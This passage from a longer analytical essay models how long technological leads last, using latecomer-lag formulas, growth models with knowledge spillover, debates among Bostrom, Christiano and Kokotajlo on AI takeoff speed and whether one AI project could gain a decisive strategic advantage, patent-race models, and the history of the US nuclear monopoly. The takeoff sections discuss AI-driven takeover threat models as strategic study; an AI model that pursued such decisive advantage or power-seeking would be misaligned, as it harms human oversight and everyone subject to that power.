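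Gubrud's conclusion depends heavily on this part of the forecast, because costs fall only if somebody is improving the tools. If industries around the world are improving them, a country can wait and benefit from their work. But if most of the progress happens inside the pioneer's secret programme, the price for everybody else may hardly change. Open Philanthropy knew of no focused effort to develop the technology around 2015, so a crash programme begun then would have had fewer close followers than Gubrud imagined. A lead of a few years might also be plenty of time for the pioneer to use it. Such a lead is a poor return on tens of billions of dollars if the aim is to sell products, but a nanofactory that doubles daily needs only about a month to reach the limits of its owner's resources.

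### How long would a latecomer take?

A simple formula puts the main influences together for a latecomer that does nothing until the pioneer announces its success:

lag in years = (1 − *s*) × *W* / *k*^*a*

*W* is the number of years the pioneer worked, *s* is the share of that work saved by imitation, and *k* is the latecomer's resources as a multiple of the pioneer's. The exponent *a* measures how much extra resources speed up the work. At *a* = 1, tripling the resources triples the speed, and at *a* = 0, extra resources make no difference.

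Suppose the pioneer took six years, imitation saves half of the work, and the latecomer has three times the resources. The remaining work would take the pioneer three years. If *a* = 1, the latecomer finishes it in one year. If *a* = 0.5, the latecomer works only about 1.7 times as fast as the pioneer and takes about 1.7 years. The table keeps *W* at six years and varies the rest.

| Share saved by imitation (*s*) | Latecomer's resources (*k*) | Lag if *a* = 1 | Lag if *a* = 0.5 |
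|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Same as pioneer | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.3 | 3 times | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0 | 3 times | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |

A latecomer with ten times the pioneer's resources catches up eight or nine months sooner than one with three times as much, but losing all the benefit of imitation delays catching up by between one year and nearly two. A rich latecomer might therefore gain more from recruiting a few of the pioneer's engineers than from tripling its budget again.

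Mansfield's averages suggest that *s* is about 0.3. His imitators spent 65 per cent as much money as the innovators in 70 per cent of the time, so their rate of spending was roughly the same, and most of the time they saved presumably came from copying. With *s* = 0.3 and three times the resources, the lag is between 1.4 and 2.4 years for the two values of *a*. However, the figures varied so widely between his products that the average is a weak guide to any single technology.

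The value of *a* is probably well below one, because some steps have to follow others. Scherer reproduces an example by the economist Richard Nelson in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which needs another 20 months of development, and a 60 per cent chance of being a poor one, which needs another 50. With one prototype, the expected total is 58 months. Building two at the same time reduces this to 50.8 months and lowers the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million, because the air force is less likely to have to develop a poor design.

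Each additional prototype helps less than the last. Three bring the expected time down to about 46 months and five to about 42, but it can't fall below 40, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing followed by 20 of development. Tripling the number of prototypes makes the project about 1.25 times as fast, which gives an *a* of only 0.2. At that value the latecomer in the original illustration would take 2.4 years. Nelson's air force adds teams only at the prototype stage, and a rich state could also add them later, so 0.2 may be too low. But any technology that needs long tests in sequence has a minimum time that money can't reduce.

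Several things could make *s* small. Much of what a successful team knows is tacit, meaning that its members can do things they could not fully write down. A published account might tell a latecomer which tool molecule to use without explaining how to prepare a clean surface or recognise a damaged tool. The latecomer may also struggle to get scarce equipment, especially if only one supplier makes it and the pioneer's government controls exports. Sometimes the imitator must repeat the pioneer's work. *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2015) gives the example of new airliners, where the second company may have to spend as much money and time as the first. Similarly, after rivals learned that American stealth aircraft worked, they took a long time to field their own.

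The starting date can matter as much as any of these. France's lag in the scenario is short because its project was already running when Japan succeeded. A pioneer that hides its success for a year adds a year to the lag of any rival waiting for proof. Japan could have gained time by announcing nothing, but its companies would then have had to keep very attractive products off the market.

A latecomer that reaches the pioneer's capability must still catch up with the number of machines or weapons the pioneer has already made. If both countries use ordinary factories, and the pioneer builds 100 aircraft a year while the latecomer starts a year later and builds 300 a year, each will have 150 aircraft six months after the latecomer's first delivery. With a lag of 1.7 years, catching up takes about ten months. Self-copying factories would make this stage much quicker, and the country with more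 energy and material would end up with the larger stock. All of this assumes the pioneer is still making the same aircraft when the latecomer arrives, which it may not be.

### Could a company protect its lead?

In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), Michael Vassar assumes that a commercial pioneer would have a few years before competitors could match it, and suggests ways to make the most of that lead. The company could charge low prices and make its costs look higher than they are. It could also hire the leading experts, keep its methods secret, and take out blocking patents, which cover methods that competitors would need whether or not the company uses them itself.

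Low prices and overstated costs could together deter competing firms, which need a profit to justify the investment. If a nanofactory made a laptop for $5 and the company sold it for $300 while appearing to spend $290, a competitor would see a thin margin and might look elsewhere. A government that wants drones or missile defences does not need a profit, and the low prices might even draw its attention. Its intelligence service could also check the claimed costs against the materials and electricity going into the plant. A small friendly state might still decide that buying was easier than building, at least while it trusted the supplier.

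Patents would be the weakest protection against a state, because a foreign government can ignore them in its own military programme and its engineers can read them. Even against companies, patents have only a modest effect. In Mansfield's sample, competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent. The median for drugs was higher, at about 30 per cent, because a competitor could otherwise work out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster by disclosing information that the innovator had kept secret.

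Hiring the experts seems more promising, since it denies rivals the knowledge they can't get from documents. A company that employed most of the few people who had ever operated such tools would keep *s* low for everyone else. This would work best early, when the field was small. But a large state could train its own specialists within a few years, forbid its citizens to leave, or outbid the company for its staff. Anyone hired from a foreign laboratory would also know people still working there.

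Secrecy might gain the company the most time, and a nanofactory is easier to keep secret than many inventions. Scherer points out that companies can hide a production process more easily than a product, because the process stays inside the plant. The company could sell laptops and keep every nanofactory on its own premises. If it sold nanofactories, customers and governments could take them apart or use them to make more. Even if it sold none, it would eventually have trouble explaining how it made its products. If its computers or materials were far better than anything its competitors could make, a well-informed ministry would realise that somebody had found a new way to manufacture things, and could start its own programme before it knew how the method worked.

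## When does a lead grow, and when does it shrink?

A latecomer that starts its own programme is usually chasing a pioneer that has kept improving. Whether the lead grows depends on how much a developer's current capability helps it make the next advance and how much of the pioneer's knowledge reaches the latecomer.

The following growth model is only an illustration, and it leaves out the leakage of knowledge for the moment. Suppose that a developer's capability, *x*, improves at this rate:

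growth in *x* per year = *c* × *x*^*β*

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *β* measures feedback from existing capability. When *β* is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. When *β* is below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises, as it might in a field where researchers make the easy discoveries first. When *β* is above 1, the percentage rises with capability. A nanofactory that only copies itself has a *β* of 1 until energy or feedstock runs short. AI systems that help design better AI systems could push *β* above 1 if they get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

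Now let a follower trace the same path *L* years later. If both start from a capability of 1 and *β* is 1, the ratio between them is e^(*cL*), however long they continue. For any other *β*, after *t* years it is

ratio = [(1 + (1 − *β*)*ct*) / (1 + (1 − *β*)*c*(*t* − *L*))]^(1/(1 − *β*))

When *β* is below 1, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow while the difference between them stays the same, so the ratio tends to 1. When *β* is above 1, both shrink and the top reaches zero first, but the outer exponent is negative, so the ratio grows without limit.

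The table shows the ratio for a one-year lead with *c* = 0.1, so every developer starts out growing at about 10 per cent a year.

| Years since the leader started | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 11 |

The follower is exactly one year behind in every cell. After a century, the ratio for *β* = 0.5 would fall to 1.02. At *β* = 2, the leader's capability would become infinite after ten years, which is impossible, so some limit must interrupt the growth before then.

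The exponent may also change over time. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that AI progress could be exponential at first and flatten later, so that rivals would close the gap with a leader stuck at a bottleneck.

### What leakage does to a lead

Suppose next that *β* is 1 and that some of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. The leader's capability is *x*₁ and the follower's is *x*₂. Their own work makes them grow at rates *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the follower also gains from spillover in proportion to the gap:

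leader's growth = *c*₁*x*₁

follower's growth = *c*₂*x*₂ + *s*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

If *r* is the ratio *x*₁/*x*₂, its proportional growth rate is *c*₁ − *c*₂ − *s*(*r* − 1). A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, which pulls the ratio down. One that is close behind has little to copy, so a faster leader can draw away again. The ratio settles where these effects balance:

long-run ratio = 1 + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*s*

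With *c*₁ = 1.0, the leader multiplies its capability by about 2.7 each year. With *c*₂ = 0.7, the follower would roughly double its capability each year without any help. If *s* = 0.5, the leader's capability settles at 1.6 times the follower's, and the follower ends up between five and six months behind.

In the formula, the long-run ratio does not depend on the size of the original lead. A leader that starts ten times ahead is only about 2.6 times ahead after one year and 1.9 times ahead after two. If both grow equally fast through their own work, the ratio falls to 1 and the lead disappears. To stay ahead, the leader must also grow faster, and even then leakage limits how far ahead it can get. Halving *s* to 0.25 would raise the long-run ratio to 2.2.

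But strong feedback can overcome leakage. If *β* is 2 and both developers have the same *c*, the ratio shrinks while the follower's own growth rate, *c* × *x*₂, is below *s*, and widens once it is above *s*. With *c* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, the follower would gain on the leader until it reached five times its starting capability, then fall behind again, even if it made no mistakes.

The feedback can also come from deployment. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. The leader deploys its systems, reinvests the gains and pulls further ahead, until neither policy changes nor market competition can help its rivals catch up. In the model's terms, this requires the returns from deployment to grow faster than the follower can copy.

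### Bostrom's argument about the speed of takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one AI project could outstrip all the others depends largely on the speed of the takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities). According to KatjaGrace's summary, he argues that a faster takeoff leaves a bigger gap between the front-runner and everyone else, and that a big enough gap gives the front-runner a decisive strategic advantage.

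If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the front-runner finishes before the rival begins, but if takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time. Bostrom's examples of past technology races have gaps of a few months to a few years. *The Polarity Problem* describes a similar comparison, between how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power and how long the next one takes to arrive, as a natural first thought about whether one system would dominate.

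Even overlapping takeoffs could produce a clear winner. Bostrom points out that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. In the *β* = 2 column of the table, for example, the leader is no more than twice as capable as the follower for the first nine years, but eleven times as capable less than a year later.

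Bostrom expects acceleration because AI would increasingly do the work of improving AI. He compares optimisation power, the effort and skill going into the improvement, with recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further progress. At the point he calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply much of the optimisation power. Each improvement then makes the next one easier to achieve, which would push *β* above 1 in the growth model. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's page on takeoff speed, reports that he also expects recalcitrance to fall and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he cannot exclude a slow one. The page disputes his argument.

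KatjaGrace notes that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A front-runner could therefore expect to have close competitors at least until then. After that, whether its lead grew would depend on how much of the project's new progress reached others.

Human organisations lose secrets through disloyal members, but Bostrom suggests that an AI project might avoid this if its systems all shared the same goals. He adds that even a rival that could watch the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach. One member of the reading group asked why the rival could not simply run the leader's code. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might be specific to different computing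 resources. Neither delay seems likely to last for years, so they would matter mainly in a fast takeoff.

Christiano objects that technologies usually spread. A small group with a technological advantage will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, he argues, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will also usually want to sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful when more people deploy it. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is different. He accepts that an abrupt jump in productivity would make it different, but thinks a large enough jump is unlikely.

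*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the public views of several participants, and lists both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting roughly hyperbolic growth, the kind that the model produces when *β* is above 1. But Christiano expects complete doublings that take about a year along the way, while Yudkowsky expects no significant ones. Robin Hanson, an economist, expects steady doubling every few weeks or months, which corresponds to a *β* of 1 and a high *c*. In that case, the ratio between leader and follower would stay the same for as long as the doubling continued and nothing leaked.

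Some of the fastest scenarios also reflect an older idea of how AI would work. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that early writers imagined explicitly programmed systems that could rewrite themselves within hours or weeks. Large language models need lengthy training, so a takeoff based on the present approach would last months or years, and several projects would advance together. A decisive advantage would then be less likely but still possible, because a lead of a few months could be large if growth became fast enough near the end.

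### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

He begins with military history, measuring power with the Elo system used to rate chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He estimates that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasons that if a thirty-year lead would once have been decisive, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be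 enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects today.

Weapons depend on the economy around them, which weakens the historical comparison. Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, but the world of 1910 would have struggled to supply Germany's tanks and aircraft with enough fuel, ammunition and parts. The thirty-year figure is also based on great powers. A company starts with a tiny fraction of their resources, so it would presumably need a longer lead to achieve the same result.

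He next answers the objection that a winner would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, every project can use published innovations and its own secret discoveries. Suppose that other researchers publish 90 ideas a year, the leading project finds 10 and keeps them secret, and its closest rival does the same with 8. After three years the leader has 300 ideas, the rival 294 and everyone else 270. The outside world has produced nine times as many ideas as the leader, but the leader still knows the most, and its lead over the rival grows by two ideas a year. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the lead grows faster still.

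Kokotajlo imagines the leading AI companies becoming secretive as progress accelerates, funded by large investments or government money while they still read everybody else's research. In his scenario, one company starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if change is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach his own thirty-year mark only if change were at least sixty times as fast.

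### Trade, numbers and leaks

Commenters mainly attacked the claim that the leader could keep its lead for several years. One objection was that a company that hoards its innovations gives up the revenue from selling them. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year from investors, while a rival that starts with the same budget sells its products, reinvests the proceeds and doubles its budget annually. After three years the rival will be spending $8 billion a year. Kokotajlo had pointed out that AI companies can go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But if AI was making the economy grow extremely fast, investors who funded a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with those who had invested in the boom.

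A company could reduce this problem by selling the use of its technology without revealing the method, as a search engine does, or as Vassar's nanofactory owner would by selling only laptops. A government has an easier solution, because it can tax the whole boom and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano's doubt was about companies. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

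Another difficulty for a leader is the number of other innovators. If AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy and data, a project must control a large share of the world's supply to outpace everyone else, which a small project can hardly do. Rivals could also pool their research and keep it from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be hard to form because AI research relies heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which might then win. His reply is much stronger if progress is limited by a shortage of insights than by a shortage of computing power.

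He also had to explain why an AI project's secrets would not leak. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He argues that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project, and that spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today.

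The spillover model supports part of this answer. If both developers grow ten times as fast through their own work (*c*₁ = 10 and *c*₂ = 7) while *s* stays at 0.5, the long-run capability ratio rises from 1.6 to 7. Leaks that are slow relative to the developers' own growth therefore allow a much larger capability gap. But the follower's delay shrinks from more than five months to a little over two, because the follower now improves much faster.

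### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Real projects use a lot of public research, which he represents as a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from the wind, the leading car gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. In the example with 300 and 294 ideas, the rival gains 98 ideas a year and needs about three weeks to reach the leader's present total. With only its own 8 ideas a year, it would need nine months. If research everywhere became ten times faster, a lead of six ideas would last about two days.

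He concludes that when a project produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century, because the leader would have to accumulate secrets ever faster.

A commenter then asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and he replied that it might. That would weaken the claim that faster progress makes winning easier. If a decisive advantage takes 3,000 ideas, the leader needs a thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year and only a three-year lead at 1,000 a year, but must be 3,000 ideas ahead in both cases.

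Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but not the conclusion that a slow takeoff could produce a winner. He now thinks that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to win. He gives no calculation for this, but share of research is the right thing to measure, because a leader that gets nine-tenths of its progress from outside is in a very different position from one that makes most of its own. He also points out that a company might not need to defeat a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

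### When does a follower give up?

The growth models take each side's effort as given, but a follower decides how hard to try. In the spillover example, if a discouraged follower let its own growth rate fall from 0.7 to 0.4, the long-run ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.2. If the follower were instead alarmed and raised its rate to 0.9, the ratio would fall to 1.2.

Economists have studied this choice in patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) credits a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and co-authors, and papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987, with studying three possibilities: a leader deters its rivals (preemption), a follower overtakes the leader (leapfrogging), or a follower becomes discouraged. In each case, firms observe and respond to each other's progress.

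A small example shows how preemption can work. Two laboratories want a prize worth $100 million, and the loser gets nothing. The leader has four steps left and the follower has five. Either can complete one step a month for $10 million or two steps a month for $30 million. Progress is certain, and each immediately sees what the other is doing. If the follower speeds up, it can finish in three months, but the leader can respond by finishing in two for $60 million and still profit. The follower cannot win, so its best choice is to stop immediately. The leader can then finish at the slow pace for $40 million.

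A lead of one step can be enough to make the follower give up. This result depends on progress being certain, on the rivals seeing exactly how far each other has got, and on the prize being large enough that the follower believes the leader would spend more if challenged. Because the follower believes this and drops out, the leader doesn't have to spend the extra money.

The follower can leapfrog the leader when the leader can't see what it is doing. Suppose the follower secretly works at double speed while the leader, thinking itself safe, completes one step a month. After a month both have three steps left. If the leader still hasn't noticed, the follower finishes three months after the start, having spent $70 million, and wins the prize a month before the leader would have finished. Under these conditions, a small lead makes the follower work harder than the leader, at least until the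 leader learns to expect it. The chance of a breakthrough that skips several steps would also give the follower a reason to continue. It might pay $20 million for a 30 per cent chance of jumping straight to the end, since that chance is worth $30 million.

Hidden progress can help a leader too. In a related model of firms racing under the risk of a disaster, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that the longer new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond. Secrecy therefore favours whichever firm speeds up first.

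Uncertainty makes a follower's discouragement more gradual. Suppose chance decides which laboratory completes the next step, with even odds each time. If the follower needs five more steps and the leader needs four, the follower has a 36 per cent chance of winning. Completing the next step would bring it level and raise that chance to 50 per cent, so it should be willing to pay nearly $14 million for that step. If the leader needed only one more step and the follower still needed five, the follower's chance would be about 3 per cent, and the next step would be worth only about $3 million to it. The follower's effort therefore falls further as the lead grows, but a close follower keeps competing because it might have better luck.

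In many industries, no single innovation ends the competition. Philippe Aghion and co-authors put "step-by-step" innovation into a model of economic growth in 2001. In such a model, a firm that has fallen behind must catch up with the leader before it can move ahead. How hard it tries depends on how much catching up would add to its profit. If a leader earns $10 million a year, a follower earns nothing and two level firms compete so fiercely that each earns $1 million, catching up adds only $1 million a year, while pulling ahead from level adds $9 million. The follower therefore has little immediate reason to make an effort, while level firms have a strong one. If level firms compete less fiercely and earn $4 million each, catching up adds $4 million and pulling ahead adds $6 million, so a small lead discourages the follower much less.

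These results apply poorly to governments, because coming second in a military technology can be worth a great deal. In the preemption example, the follower could finish at the slow pace for $50 million, so if second place were worth $60 million, it would continue even though it was certain to lose. A country that got its first nanofactory a month after a rival could still use it to build defences, and a country with the second atomic bomb could still deter the country with the first. A government that expected a rival to dominate it might also respond to the rival's small lead by spending more, where a company with only a patent at stake would quit.

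## How long did the American nuclear lead last, and what did it buy?

Joseph Stalin responded to the American lead in nuclear weapons by spending more. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later it destroyed Hiroshima with another. Stalin already had a small bomb programme, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a vastly larger programme. The first Soviet bomb went off in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks.

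That is the usual figure for the lead, but the lead was shorter in hydrogen bombs and much longer in number of weapons.

### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. On 31 January 1950, President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. By then he knew about the Soviet test, and that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, had just confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the confession definitely influenced Truman's second order and may have influenced the first.

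The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT, about 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

The 1953 Soviet device often isn't counted as a true hydrogen bomb because of its design, which had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a fission bomb. Ord notes that most of its power came from fission. It yielded about 400 kilotons (thousand tons of TNT), and engineers could not have made the design much more powerful. The American device used radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage, and this design can be scaled up almost without limit. According to the National Security Archive (2018),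 analysts later concluded that a blast in late 1955 was the first Soviet test of a two-stage bomb.

By that standard, the Soviet Union was three years behind. But the American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could have carried it. The Soviet device of 1953 was small enough for a bomber. In the spring of 1954, the United States first tested two-stage bombs that an aircraft could drop. Its lead in usable two-stage weapons was therefore less than two years.

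Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers give these lags:

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States, even though British scientists had helped to build the American one. The delay was partly because Congress cut off the exchange of nuclear information in 1946. China, which had Soviet technical help until about 1960, tested its first fission bomb four years after France but its first fusion bomb a year before France.

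### What did American officials expect?

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the American government's wartime research, made one of the better forecasts. In September 1944 they told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. The armed services were less accurate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1965, the Army guessed 1960, and the Air Force said 1952.

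The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts refined them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that in October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) put the earliest remotely possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The agency repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) notes that it did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

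The analysts went wrong mainly over uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Then an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts recognised that this was more than their estimates of Soviet reserves could support, but they trusted those estimates anyway.

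Steury also blames American analysts for using their own country's experience as a timetable, since the Soviet Union had spies, German specialists and the certainty that a bomb would work. But the American timetable was nearly right. American scientists started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 and a half months later. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and at the American pace a bomb test would have followed in early August 1949, three weeks before the actual one. CIA analysts made a similar calculation in June 1947. They assumed the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, counted forward from that month, and arrived at January 1950. They called this date the absolute lower limit, but the Soviet test took place five months earlier.

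The United States might not have noticed the end of its monopoly. On 3 September 1949, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. The detection system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. Laboratories found the products of a recent fission explosion in the dust, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Burr writes that the Soviet leadership didn't know the United States could detect a test, and had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up.

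### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies began supplying useful information in September 1941, four years before Hiroshima, when John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb. The most valuable material may have arrived in March 1943, probably from Fuchs. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was evenly mixed with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. Such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which is extremely hard to make. The spies revealed that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium. That led Soviet physicists to try other layouts, and they soon found that lumps of uranium spaced out inside the moderator would work.

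The same intelligence revealed that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Because plutonium is chemically different from uranium, the two are far easier to separate than two forms of uranium. But a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once. By October 1945, Fuchs had supplied a very detailed description of the American implosion bomb. Ord reports an estimate that the intelligence totalled 10,000 typewritten pages.

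The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Lobner puts its yield at about 22 kilotons and says it may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet designers had a lighter, more powerful design of their own, but Stalin's officials wanted one they knew would work. The designers tested their own version in 1951.

Ord and Burr both report that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Ord traces the two-year figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on the fact that the Soviet Union learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans published an official account of their project. Without the spies, the first test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. That is still about two years earlier than the CIA's most probable date, so espionage explains only part of the surprise.

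The Soviet programme's main shortage at first was uranium, which spies couldn't supply. According to Igor Kurchatov, the scientist in charge, uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. Much of the later supply came from ore that was only one or two per cent uranium, while the best ore in Western hands was 50 per cent or more. Western purchases of the rich deposits raised the Soviet Union's costs, but couldn't stop a government willing to mine poor ones. German specialists also helped. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the Nazi government, set up production at Elektrostal, near Moscow, with several of his former colleagues. Other Germans worked on separating uranium isotopes at Sukhumi on the Black Sea.

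Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 not to worry about cost. Hundreds of thousands of people eventually worked on the Soviet bomb project, many of them prisoners who mined uranium or built the plants. Even so, it took four years from when it got top priority, compared with three for the American project.

This makes the Soviet Union an unusual latecomer. In the earlier formula for a latecomer's lag, its *s* was high because imitation saved a great deal of work, but its *k* was below one because it had fewer resources than the pioneer. Its economy was much smaller than America's, and the war had devastated its western regions. It caught up by imposing sacrifices that few governments could have demanded in peacetime.

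### How much could the monopoly do?

For most of the four years, the United States had very few bombs. The table compares the official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Different dates and counting rules may explain some of the disagreement.

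| Year | Bombs (official) | Total yield, kilotons | Average yield, kilotons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 | 235 |

According to official figures, the American nuclear stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months during the monopoly, and 70 per cent of the 1949 total was added in the final year. The United States had few bombs to use in the first two or three years, when a Soviet bomb was furthest away. The American thermonuclear test of November 1952 released more than twice as much energy as all the bombs in the 1949 stockpile combined.

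Even these numbers overstate what was ready. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1947 the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few bombs they had. A team of about forty people needed around two days to assemble one bomb, so a single team would have needed more than three months to assemble fifty. Only 23 of the B-29 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs were still operational at the end of 1946, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets and return.

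Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Someone present when Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Few other people knew the number. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy hid the arsenal's weakness, but it also made it harder for Congress to judge how much the monopoly was worth.

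By early 1949, the American war plan, TROJAN, assigned 133 atomic bombs to targets in 70 Soviet cities, to be dropped over about 30 days. The United States had 56 bombs that January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May, a committee of six officers reported on what the attack would achieve. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. It estimated up to 2.7 million deaths, 4 million other casualties, and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity.

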